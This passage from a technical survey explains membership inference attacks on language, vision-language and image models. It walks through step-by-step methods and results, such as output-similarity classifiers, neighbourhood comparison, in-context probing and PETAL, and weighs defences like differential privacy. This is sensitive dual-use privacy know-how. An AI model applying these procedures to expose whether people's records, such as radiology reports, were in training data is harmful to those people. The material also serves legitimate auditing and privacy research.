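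However, that 61% is weak evidence. Alice's 50,000 test sentences make only 100 groups, so the best classifier got 61 right. Someone guessing would get at least 61 right about 2% of the time, and the best of five classifiers is more likely to reach that score by chance. The results on Bob's own models are more convincing.

Hisamoto and colleagues also tested kinds of text that Alice's model had not been trained on. All of these sentences were non-members, so a classifier's accuracy on them measures only how often it answered "non-member". The decision tree, one of the five classifiers, gave that answer for 94.1% of sentences from the Koran, 80.2% of film subtitles, 67.2% of documents about medicines and 67.1% of TED talks. Another classifier scored 100% by giving it for every sentence. The unfamiliar texts generally had lower BLEU scores, and a classifier can treat a poor translation as a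 sign of non-membership without being able to recognise members. The same explanation applies to the high accuracies for sentences containing words absent from the training data.

### Summaries of chats, news and radiology reports

Tang and colleagues had more success with single records. They fine-tuned the pre-trained model BART on three datasets: SAMSum (invented chat conversations), CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and MIMIC (radiology reports). The tester trained one shadow model per dataset on separate data of the same kind. A classifier then learned to recognise members from ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and the model's confidence in its summary.

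They tried several classifiers. These are the results for a small neural network, which did best overall:

| Dataset | Training pairs | AUC | Members detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 13,369 | 0.658 | 2.15% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 252,085 | 0.558 | 1.17% |
| MIMIC | 78,544 | 0.707 | 3.05% |

On MIMIC, the classifier flagged 305 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members, so 97% of the reports it flagged were members. If only 1% of the candidates were members, instead of half, the same rates would mean that about 24% of the flagged reports were members.

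The confidence feature was useless. Tang and colleagues suggest that the cause is beam search, which keeps several candidate summaries during generation and returns one with a high probability. Confidence is therefore high for members and non-members alike. ROUGE-2 was the most useful feature on SAMSum. A classifier given the raw summaries instead of the similarity scores did worse than the small neural network on all three datasets.

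Replacing BART with FLAN-T5, another pre-trained model, gave similar results, with AUCs of 0.670, 0.563 and 0.721. The shadow model didn't need the same architecture as the target, although the attack worked best when the architectures matched.

Two differences may explain why single summaries leaked membership and single translations did not. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on far fewer examples, and a summary leaves more freedom than a translation does in what to include and how to say it. When many outputs would be acceptable, a close match to the reference is less likely to be a coincidence.

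### Training length, dataset size and defences

The attack's AUC rose steadily as BART trained longer on SAMSum. Developers often stop training when performance on held-out data is best, which here was after five epochs, but by then the attack already worked well. Stopping after three epochs would have reduced the AUC considerably with little loss in quality. A developer would have trouble identifying that point from the quality of the summaries alone, without running the attack.

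More training data helped to protect individual records. When Tang and colleagues increased the share of SAMSum or CNN/DailyMail used for training from 10% to 100%, the AUC fell steadily. Size can't explain every difference between datasets, since MIMIC has almost six times as many training pairs as SAMSum and leaked more. The length of the summaries may matter too. Tang and colleagues capped them at 50 tokens for MIMIC, 60 for SAMSum and 140 for CNN/DailyMail, and the AUC was highest for MIMIC and lowest for CNN/DailyMail. They also found that the members detected with few false alarms had shorter reference summaries on average.

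They then tested L2 regularisation and differential privacy as defences on SAMSum. Differential privacy caps each record's contribution to every training update and adds noise. A lower privacy budget, written $\epsilon$, means stronger protection. ROUGE-L, here on a scale of 0 to 100, measures the quality of the summaries:

| Defence | Attack AUC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.658 | 37.4 |
| L2 regularisation, strength 6 | 0.593 | 34.3 |
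| L2 regularisation, strength 12 | 0.526 | 29.1 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon=200$ | 0.641 | 37.2 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon=100$ | 0.545 | 32.3 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon=8$ | 0.505 | 27.3 |

The strictest setting reduced the attack to chance level but lowered the ROUGE-L score by about a quarter. For a given loss of quality, the two defences protected about equally well against this attack. Only differential privacy also guarantees a mathematical limit on what any other attack could reveal, but that limit is very loose with a privacy budget as large as 100 or 200.

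*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for a Llama model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned with differential privacy. Ten attacks that use token probabilities reached AUCs of only 0.501 to 0.537, even at privacy settings as loose as $\epsilon=100$. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which reduces leakage by itself, so differential privacy may not be the only reason the AUCs were low.

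### When a good model matches the reference anyway

Output similarity has two basic limits. First, the tester needs the reference summary, which a document's owner may not have if the developer commissioned it. Tang and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by altering the document and comparing the resulting summaries with each other. Second, plain text has no separate reference. A tester can instead compare the model's continuation of a passage with the real one, an approach that *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* tries to improve on.

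The other limit is that a good model may produce the reference, or something very close to it, without having trained on the pair. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, using a set of instructions and answers that Databricks published after the model's training data ended. They collected the model's responses to the instructions before and after fine-tuning it on the dataset for three epochs, and counted a response as a near-copy if its BERTScore against the reference answer was above 0.95.

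| Type of instruction | Number | Near-copies before fine-tuning | Near-copies after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 1,773 | 135 | 151 |
| Open questions | 3,742 | 54 | 180 |
| Classification | 2,136 | 168 | 869 |
| Information retrieval | 1,506 | 263 | 290 |

In total, near-copies rose from 620 to 1,490 out of 9,157 responses after fine-tuning. A tester who called every near-copy a member would detect 16% of members and wrongly flag 7% of non-members. For information retrieval, the rule would barely distinguish members from non-members, because 17% of responses were near-copies before fine-tuning and 19% afterwards.

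Some instructions have only one sensible answer, so a model can match the reference without having trained on it. For example, one instruction names two of the three daughters of Alice's parents and asks for the third, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the reference answer before fine-tuning. Its answers to "What is a verb?" are more revealing. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a standard definition. Afterwards, it gave the same examples as the reference in the same order, from swimming to skydiving, and repeated the reference's point about a dog going for a bike ride with a human.

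A tester therefore needs to know what a model would have answered without training on the dataset. Zhou and colleagues estimate this with reference models:

1. The tester chooses five open models that have not trained on the dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it.
2. The tester keeps only the instructions for which every fine-tuned copy's response is much closer to the reference answer than the original model's response.
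3. The tester puts these instructions to the suspect model and checks whether its responses are much closer to those of the fine-tuned copies than to those of the originals.
4. If this is true for more than half of the instructions, the tester concludes that the suspect model trained on the dataset.

The second step removes questions that the original models already answer correctly, such as the one about the third daughter. Without this step, the method classified every suspect model as a non-member, because most instructions barely changed the models' responses.

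Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with 20 models that had trained on it and 20 that had not. The method was right in all 160 cases. In a harder test, they split each dataset in half and checked whether the method would wrongly conclude that models trained on one half had used the other. It avoided this error in 95 of 100 cases. These results are far better than those for single records, but they apply only to the dataset as a whole. The tester also needs the full dataset and enough computing power to fine-tune five models.

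### Pooling answers about images

Models that answer questions about images also train on reference answers. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA, an open model of this kind, and compared its answers with the references for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. When they used embeddings to measure similarity, the AUC for single records was only 0.567.

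They then pooled records, for example all the scans of one patient. In one version of their test, the tester also collects records that the model can't have trained on, such as ones newer than the model, and computes

$$z=\frac{\bar s_t-\bar s_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2/g_t+\sigma_r^2/g_r}}.$$

Here $\bar s_t$ is the average similarity for the records in question, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation and $g_t$ is the number of records. The symbols with subscript $r$ are the same quantities for the known non-members. A large $z$ means the model's answers are closer to the references than chance would explain. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of questions are equally easy.

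With 20 questions per set, all requiring complex reasoning, the AUC was 0.934 with ROUGE-2 and 0.814 with OpenAI's embeddings. Hu and colleagues explain that a good model can answer correctly about an image whether or not it trained on it, so the meaning of its answer reveals little about membership. Training mainly affects the choice of words, such as which of two synonyms the model uses. This agrees with Tang and colleagues, whose most useful feature was ROUGE-2.

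For detailed descriptions of images, the AUC with ROUGE-2 was only 0.716. Hu and colleagues suggest that a description has a more definite right answer than a reasoning question, so the model comes close to the reference whether or not it was trained on the example. Longer answers were also harder to classify, because once the model chooses a word that differs from the reference, that word influences all the later ones, and even a member's answer diverges from the reference.

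*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a membership test for a single image that needs no reference answer. The attacker asks the model to describe the image, then measures how well the description fits using CLIP, a separate model that produces comparable embeddings for images and text. On 300 members and 300 non-members, the test achieved an AUC of 0.821 for LLaVA-1.5.

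This result is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' experiments, in which a similar comparison of images and text was entirely ineffective on LLaVA and another recent model. Hu and colleagues drew members and non-members at random from the same data, whereas Li and colleagues used an existing benchmark. If that benchmark's non-member images are harder to describe, part of the AUC reflects this difficulty rather than training. Li and colleagues' decision rule is also too lenient to support an accusation, because it sets the threshold at the average score of known non-members and would typically flag about half of all non-members as members.

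The most successful text-only attacks on fine-tuned language models don't compare whole outputs. PETAL, for example, uses the similarity of individual tokens to estimate their probabilities. Lu and colleagues report that it achieved an AUC of 0.902 on a three-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. Tang and colleagues' AUC on the same data was 0.558, but the models and training differed too much for a direct comparison.

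### Image generators

For an image generator, the record itself serves as the reference, and the tester measures how closely the model can reproduce it. The 2021 survey by Hongsheng Hu and colleagues describes two older designs. A generative adversarial network turns random numbers into images, so a tester can generate many and measure the distance from the record to the nearest one. A variational autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so a tester with access to both steps can measure the reconstruction error. Diffusion models, a newer design, learn to remove noise from images. A tester who can run that step adds noise to the record and measures the model's error in predicting the noise. A low error suggests membership. A tester who can see only finished images can compare reconstructions with the record instead. Lu and colleagues describe work by Pang and colleagues on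 fine-tuned diffusion models, in which reconstructions of members were substantially closer to the originals than those of non-members. As with text, easy records cause false alarms, since a model can reconstruct a photograph of a plain blue sky well without having trained on it.

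## Changing the input and measuring how the output responds

A tester who can send several queries can alter an input slightly and measure how much the model's output or score changes. The size of this change can be evidence of membership because a model's output tends to be more stable for records it trained on. The approach works well on overfitted classifiers, but results for text are much more mixed.

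### Distance to the decision boundary

The correctness rule calls every correctly classified record a member, whether the classifier barely gets it right or is nearly certain. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) told these cases apart by estimating each record's distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes, shows why distance can stand in for confidence. It multiplies the features of a record $x$ by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a probability. If $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, the distance to the boundary is

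$$d=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}=\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The length of the weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert$, is the same for every record, so ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. If the length is 2, a probability of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of 1.10 and a probability of 0.99 to a distance of 2.30.

A tester can estimate these distances from labels alone. If the tester adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, a record at distance $d$ keeps its label with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=2$, the first record keeps its label in 71% of noisy copies and the second in 87%. The tester can therefore find which record had the higher confidence by counting labels over enough copies.

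Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the relationship is only approximate for them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured stability in three ways. They added noise, or flipped random entries in records of yes-or-no features. They rotated images or shifted them by a few pixels. They also searched for the nearest misclassified image, starting from an image with a different label and moving along the boundary towards the original.

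The table gives attack accuracy when half the test records are members. The label-only figures come from the boundary search for the two image datasets and from adding noise to the input for the others.

| Data | Correctness rule | Confidence attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
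| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Bangkok locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack was never more than four percentage points behind the confidence attack, and on two datasets it was ahead. It can do better with less information because the confidence attack doesn't make the best use of the probabilities. Rotating and shifting images was less effective, reaching 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

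These attacks require many queries. The noise attack used 10,000 per record. On CIFAR-10, the boundary search needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the confidence attack, and those queries cost roughly $0.25 at the time.

These attacks also defeat defences that disguise the probabilities without changing the labels. MemGuard, one such defence, reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50% on all six datasets but had no effect on the label-only attacks. Reducing overfitting does not always reduce leakage either. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on shifted copies of its images, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the confidence attack became less accurate. But the attack that shifts images became more accurate, because the model had trained on the shifted copies.

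In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, Li and Zhang (2020) ran a similar boundary search and found that members lie farther from the boundary on average, but an average difference doesn't make individual answers reliable. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, tested the earlier label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Even at the most favourable threshold that still detected more than 1% of members, precision was only 61% to 71%. They blame using one distance threshold for all records, which is also the weakness of the simple loss attack.

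### Altering a document and comparing the summaries

Text has no direct equivalent of this distance. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that language isn't continuous the way images are. A tester can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change a word by 1%. A text generator also has no single label to flip. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that changing one input token can change the next token the model writes, whether or not the text is a member.

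Tang and colleagues, who compared summaries with references, therefore measured how much the summaries varied:

1. The tester makes altered copies of a document by replacing 10% of its words with synonyms, by swapping sentences, or by translating it into French, Spanish or German and back. The first two methods produce six copies each and back-translation produces three.
2. The tester asks the target to summarise the original and every copy.
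3. The tester measures the similarity of each summary to the reference summary.
4. A classifier trained on a shadow model's summaries reads all the similarity scores and answers "member" or "non-member".

The spread of the scores can help distinguish members from non-members even when the average does not. Suppose four summaries of a member have ROUGE-L scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, while those of a non-member have 0.60, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.65. Both sets average 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.014 for the member and 0.094 for the non-member. Tang and colleagues also found a noticeably lower standard deviation for members in real summaries.

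The improvement over similarity alone was nevertheless small. These are the AUCs for their small neural network:

| Evidence | SAMSum chats | CNN/DailyMail news | MIMIC radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of one summary to the reference | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.707 |
| With synonym copies added | 0.662 | 0.562 | 0.711 |
| With sentence-swapped copies added | 0.670 | 0.563 | 0.713 |
| With back-translated copies added | 0.668 | 0.559 | 0.707 |
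| Sentence-swapped copies, no reference | 0.571 | 0.531 | 0.602 |

The SAMSum test had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so an AUC near 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.012. The rise from 0.658 to 0.670 could be due to chance on its own, but sentence swapping raised the AUC for all four types of classifier on all three datasets, so the effect is probably real but small.

The last row of the table comes from a version for testers who have the document but no reference summary. It compares the summaries of the altered copies with the summary of the original document. Across the four classifiers, the AUC was 0.57 to 0.58 on SAMSum and 0.59 to 0.61 on MIMIC. This is well below the result with references, but the loss was smaller when few false positives were allowed. At a 0.1% false-positive rate on MIMIC, the neural network detected 2.67% of members without references, compared with 3.05%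 from the similarity of a single summary to its reference. The tester still needs similar documents with summaries to train the shadow model.

### Comparing a text's loss with the loss of near-copies

With probability access, a tester can measure changes too small to alter any word of the output. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, used near-copies of a text to estimate how predictable it would be without training. If $\ell(x)$ is the model's loss on the text and $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_n$ are the near-copies, the score is

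$$D(x)=\ell(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(\tilde x_j).$$

A clearly negative value suggests membership, because the model finds this exact wording easier to predict than equally plausible alternatives.

Suppose a member has a loss of 2.40 and its three near-copies have losses of 2.65, 2.70 and 2.75, which average 2.70. Its score is 2.40 − 2.70 = −0.30. A more predictable non-member has a loss of 1.50, and its near-copies have losses of 1.45, 1.50 and 1.55, so its score is 0. Loss alone would rank the non-member as more likely to be a member, but the score reverses that order.

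The near-copies have to be as natural as the original, or their loss will be higher for that reason alone. Mattern and colleagues replaced one word at a time with a substitute chosen by the language model BERT. They first deleted a random 70% of the numbers that represent the original word, which left BERT some information about its meaning. If they had hidden the word completely, BERT might have replaced "great" with "bad" in "The movie was great". They kept the 100 most suitable near-copies of each text.

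On GPT-2 models fine-tuned on news, tweets and Wikipedia text, the AUCs were 0.79, 0.77 and 0.62, compared with 0.64, 0.60 and 0.52 for the plain loss. Using the original GPT-2 as a reference model gave 0.76, 0.75 and 0.54. A reference model trained on other texts from the same source did much better, at 0.94, 0.89 and 0.90, but testers rarely have such texts.

Later tests have been less favourable. Duan and colleagues found that the method did no better than the plain loss on the Pile. Lu and colleagues tried it on three models, each fine-tuned for two epochs on three datasets. It did worse than the plain loss in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.67 compared with 0.70 to 0.93.

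The subtraction may be part of the problem because it cancels much of the evidence. A near-copy shares all but one word with the original, so training on the original also makes most of the near-copy more probable. The remaining evidence comes mainly from the replaced word and its effect on the words after it.

### Reference texts written by the target

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, combined near-copies with a reference model. To get suitable data for the reference model, they had the target write it:

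1. The tester prompts the target with short pieces of public text, preferably from the same field as the suspected training data, and collects what it writes.
2. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the original, pre-trained model on this generated text. The copy becomes the reference model.
3. The tester makes pairs of altered texts, $x_j^+$ and $x_j^-$, that differ from the candidate text in roughly opposite directions.
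4. For each model, the tester computes how far the candidate's probability exceeds the average for the altered texts,

$$V(x)=p(x)-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(p(x_j^+)+p(x_j^-)\right),$$

and subtracts the reference model's value from the target's.

A high result suggests membership. The paper defines $V$ with the opposite sign but still labels high values as members, so applying its formulas as written would swap members and non-members.

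Fu and colleagues fine-tuned four models with up to seven billion parameters on three datasets for ten epochs. The method had an average AUC of 0.924 and detected 46.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The altered texts contributed little to this performance. In tests on two of the models, the average AUC was 0.917 with the full method, 0.893 without the altered texts, and 0.648 without the reference model. Fu and colleagues suggest leaving out the altered texts when queries are limited.

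The method requires token probabilities from the target and the ability to fine-tune the target's pre-trained version. It doesn't need many generated texts, since 1,000 queries worked about as well as 10,000. Its success varies with the data. Lu and colleagues gave it an even better reference model, fine-tuned on real texts from the same source as the target's training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method then detected 44% to 60% of members among news summaries but only 2% to 4% among answers to medical questions.

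### Giving the model a hint

Lu and colleagues' method, in-context probing, measures how much a hint helps the model predict an answer. Further training on a member should improve the model's predictions less than training on a non-member, because the model has already learned most of what it can from the member. They checked this by fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions and answers, then training it briefly on a mixture of members and non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members.

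An outside tester can't train the target further, so the method puts a hint $C$ in front of the question. For a question $x$ with a known answer $y$, the score is

$$S(x,y)=\min_{C}\left[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid C,x)\right],$$

where the minimum picks the most helpful of several hints. If the best hint raises a member's log-probability from −40 to −38, the score is −2. If it raises a non-member's from −40 to −25, the score is −15. Scores closer to zero suggest membership.

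A hint can be a similar question and answer from a public dataset, a different answer to the same question written by another model, or the real answer with some words hidden. Hints from public data were a reasonable but imperfect substitute for training. The improvement from a hint had a rank correlation of 0.547 with the improvement from a real training step, where 1 would mean that both ranked the records in the same order.

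On a Llama model trained to follow instructions, hints made from the record itself gave AUCs of 0.942 for medical questions, 0.959 for medical instructions and 0.965 for news summaries. The plain loss gave 0.770, 0.907 and 0.929. A classifier that counted words and never queried the model stayed close to 0.5, so obvious differences in wording don't explain the result. On Pythia, which is worse at using examples in its prompt, the method did slightly worse than the plain loss for news summaries (0.845 versus 0.851).

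This is the strongest evidence that altering the input can help membership inference on text, but it comes from fine-tuned models. Lu and colleagues also ran the method with probabilities estimated from text alone and reported AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94.

### A negative result on pre-trained models

He and colleagues adapted Tang and colleagues' approach to pre-trained models, which have no reference summaries. They gave Pythia-6.9B the first part of a Wikipedia text and three altered versions of it, then compared the model's continuations with the real one. They altered the texts by replacing 15% of the words, swapping 15% of the words with their neighbours, or back-translating them.

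| Membership score | AUC | Members detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations after word replacement | 0.49 | 0.3% |
| Continuations after word swaps | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| Continuations after back-translation | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Perplexity, with probability access | 0.64 | 6.2% |

The three text-only scores did no better than guessing, even though He and colleagues tried several lengths for the opening passage and reported the best result. The members described older events than the non-members, which may explain part of perplexity's advantage, but the text-only scores didn't detect even that difference.

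He and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. A pre-trained model sees most texts only once or a few times, so its responses to members are hardly more stable than to non-members. And replacing whole words is too coarse to reveal such a small difference. Computer code was an exception, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.78 on the same model. He and colleagues suggest that models are especially uncertain about unfamiliar code, which would make the difference large enough to detect.

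Their results on fine-tuned models suggest that few exposures can't be the whole explanation. On a Llama model fine-tuned on medical conversations, word replacement reached an AUC of 0.65 and perplexity 0.86. On a smaller model fine-tuned on history texts, perplexity reached 0.75 but word replacement stayed at 0.50. The smaller model had retained evidence of membership that the altered inputs didn't reveal.

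The choice of score may also have contributed. Training shadow models is impractical at the scale of pre-training, so He and colleagues classified each text by its average similarity. Tang and colleagues' classifier could also use the spread, which was the only difference between the two sets of summaries in the earlier example.

Three experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- **Number of exposures:** Insert texts into a training run once, twice, four times and eight times, as Banaei and colleagues did, and apply the same edits to all of them. If too few exposures cause the failure, the AUC should rise with the number of copies.
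- **Size of the edits:** Keep the number of exposures fixed and add noise of different strengths to the embeddings of the input tokens. If whole-word edits are too coarse, weak noise should separate members from non-members better. He and colleagues propose finer edits of this kind for future work, but they require access to the model's weights.
- **Choice of score:** Recalculate the results from the same continuations, using the spread of their similarity scores instead of the average. This requires no new queries.

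Fu and colleagues offer a little evidence on the second point, having found that finer edits helped slightly. With their reference model, adding noise to the embeddings gave an average AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.930 for their paired word replacements and 0.918 for ordinary near-copies. However, they tested fine-tuned models and had access to the models' probabilities.

### Choosing the size of an edit

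An edit is useful only if it affects members and non-members differently, and this depends on the edit's size. With a noise level of 0.1, the two records at distances of 1.10 and 2.30 from the boundary both keep their labels practically every time. With a noise level of 50, they keep them 51% and 52% of the time, barely above chance. The difference between the two rates is largest, at 17 percentage points, with a noise level of about 1.7, which lies between the two distances.

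The same pattern holds for real images. On CIFAR-10, Choquette-Choo and colleagues outperformed the correctness rule by using rotations of 1 to 8 degrees or shifts of one or two pixels. Smaller changes rarely altered the predicted label, and larger ones caused errors on both members and non-members.

For text, the right size of an edit depends on its purpose. Near-copies should be as predictable as the original would be if the model had not trained on it, so they should differ from it very little. When Mattern and colleagues replaced two words instead of one, detection on the news data fell from 8.3% to 4.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Hints need much larger edits. Lu and colleagues got the best results when they hid about 30% to 70% of the answer's words. With fewer hidden, the hint revealed the answer for both members and non-members, and with more than 80% hidden, it helped with neither.

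A tester who can see only the model's text output needs edits large enough to change the output without changing what a good output would say. Swapping sentences keeps every word of the document, which may be why it worked best for summaries. Increasing the number of near-copies from 5 to 100 also raised Mattern and colleagues' detection rate on news from 3.0% to 8.3%.

The safest way to choose the size of the edits is to fine-tune an open model on similar data, so that its members are known, and try a range of sizes on it. The tester should pick the size that detects the most members at the false-positive rate the real test will use, then check it on records not used to choose it. The comparison should include a score without any edits, since that would have worked better on several of the models above.

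A single size of change may still suit some records badly. Peng and colleagues set the size separately for each image, using models they had trained on other data. They increased the change until those models were no longer confident of the correct class, then sent the altered image to the target once. If the target still classified it correctly, they called the original image a member. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the highest precision from 71% to 96%. A tester could try the same with documents by adding edits to each one until models that never trained on it produce substantially different summaries, then checking whether the target's summary also changes.

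## Estimating hidden probabilities from repeated text samples

Even when a service returns no token probabilities, its software uses them to choose every word of the reply. A tester who sends the same prompt many times can therefore estimate a word's probability by counting how often it comes next. If "Tuesday" follows "Mayor Quill resigned on" in 20 of 100 replies, its probability is about 0.2. For a word with probability $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $M$ samples is

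$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}},$$

or 0.04 in this example. The count estimates the model's own probability only if the service doesn't reshape the distribution, for instance by sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely words even more likely.

Errors in the estimates for single words partly cancel out when averaged over a whole text. If a text has 200 words, each with a probability of 0.2, and the tester takes 100 samples per word, the standard error of the average log-likelihood is about 0.014. That is less than the average rise of 0.0221 per token that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2. Rarer words are much harder to estimate, and the tester still needs a baseline for each text.

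### Comparing whole continuations with the real ending

SaMIA, a 2025 method from Kaneko and colleagues, never estimates individual words. The tester gives the model the first half of a text, samples $M$ continuations and measures how much each one overlaps with the real second half. As Niu and colleagues write it, the score is

$$S_{\text{SaMIA}}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{ROUGE}_N\left(x_{\text{cand}}^{(j)},\,x_{\text{suffix}}\right),$$

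where $x_{\text{cand}}^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th continuation and $x_{\text{suffix}}$ is the real ending.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use a similar procedure but measure overlap by coverage. This is the share of words in the real ending that belong to a sequence of at least $L$ words also found in the continuation. Suppose the real ending is "resigned on Tuesday after a long dispute" and the model generates "resigned on Friday after a long illness". With $L=3$, only "after a long" counts, so coverage is 3/7, or 0.43. With $L=2$, "resigned on" counts too, and coverage is 5/7, or 0.71.

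The attack sampled 50 continuations per text, or 100 for books, and kept the highest coverage instead of the average. A model is unlikely to reproduce a non-member closely even once, so a single close match is strong evidence of membership. On book excerpts, the attack worked better with more samples, and it worked best at a temperature near 1.

The method did well on famous books, which may appear many times in a model's training data. For three versions of GPT-3.5, the AUC for coverage was 0.84 to 0.91, with excerpts from books published after 2023 as the non-members. On the Pile, where members and non-members come from the same sources, coverage's AUC was 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia models, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the plain loss on the same texts.

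### Whether GPT-4o resists better than older models

Hallinan and colleagues also tested several OpenAI models on Wikipedia text and concluded that newer models resist membership inference better. Their evidence comes from a test set they built from two versions of the same article summaries. The versions from the end of 2016 are the presumed members, and versions edited in 2024 or later are the non-members. They also ran an existing test set, WikiMIA-24, in which members and non-members are different articles, written before 2017 and after March 2024. The table shows AUCs for coverage:

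| Model | Two versions of the same articles | Old and new articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (three versions) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.65–0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o leaks less than GPT-3.5 on the first test set and much more on the second. The first is the better test because it keeps the subject constant, but its result doesn't show that OpenAI improved its privacy protection. GPT-4o's training data ends in late 2023 and GPT-3.5's in 2021, so GPT-4o may have trained on later versions of the same articles. That would have made the 2024 wording easier for it to predict and narrowed the gap.

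### Why long continuations drift

He et al. illustrate the main weakness of whole continuations with the sentence "Donald Trump is a president". Given "Donald", a model that trained on this sentence might still continue with "Duck is a cartoon character". Every word after the first mistake continues a different sentence, so it reveals almost nothing about the original.

The chance of matching the true text exactly falls quickly with length. If a model has a 30% chance of producing the true next word at each step, it has a 0.24% chance of getting five in a row. Even with 50 continuations, the chance that at least one matches the first five words is about 11%.

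To keep a wrong guess from affecting later positions, the tester asks for one word at a time. The tester sends "Donald", then "Donald Trump", then "Donald Trump is", and keeps only the first word of each reply. This works because each new prompt contains the true text, not the model's earlier guesses.

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* compared sampling single words, as SimMIA does, with sampling continuations of the first half of each text. On Pythia-6.9B, sampling single words gave AUCs of 0.701 for texts of 32 words, 0.754 for 64 words and 0.732 for 128 words. Sampling continuations gave 0.558, 0.501 and 0.477. The decline was more gradual when He and colleagues scored 2, 4, 8 and 16 generated tokens per query instead of one.

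### Why exact matching gives many zeros

Counting exact matches fails for rare words. A word with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 90% of sets of ten samples and from 37% of sets of 100. Testers often need rare words most because, as Song and Shmatikov found, they carry most of the evidence of membership.

A count of zero also makes the average log-likelihood undefined, so the tester has to add a small constant, and the result then depends heavily on luck. With a constant of $10^{-8}$, a word that never appears contributes −18.4 to the sum, while a word that appears once in ten samples contributes −2.3. In a 32-word text, one lucky sample therefore raises the average by 0.50, far more than training on a text once usually does.

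The newer methods reduce this problem by giving partial credit for similar words. If the true word is "Tuesday" and the model writes "Monday", the tester can infer that the model expected a weekday, even though the count for "Tuesday" is still zero.

### PETAL: from similarity to an approximate perplexity

PETAL, from He and colleagues, needs only one generated token per position. It relies on the tendency of language models to give similar probabilities to tokens with similar meanings. If a model continues "We all" with "like" instead of "hate", then "love" was probably a likely token too. The method has four steps:

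1. The tester runs an open model on the candidate text. At each position, the tester records the log-probability of the true token and the similarity between the true token and the one the open model would generate.
2. The tester fits a straight line, with slope $\beta$ and intercept $\alpha$, that predicts the log-probability from the similarity.
3. The tester gives the target the true text up to each position, collects one token and measures its similarity $s_i$ to the true token.
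4. The tester uses the line to convert these similarities into estimated log-probabilities, and computes an approximate perplexity:

$$\tilde{\mathcal P}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\beta s_i+\alpha)\right).$$

A low value suggests membership. On Wikipedia texts, similarity and log-probability had an average correlation of 0.765. The slope was between 3.47 and 3.83 for four quite different open models, which supports using a line fitted on one model for another.

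PETAL performed almost as well as the perplexity attack it imitates. On Wikipedia texts, both attacks had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64 on four open models. On samples from the Pile, PETAL averaged 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for true perplexity. It was noticeably worse on arXiv papers, perhaps because the open model handled mathematical markup poorly. On two fine-tuned models, PETAL reached 0.87 and 0.74, within 0.01 of true perplexity. For commercial models, He and colleagues report AUCs of 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

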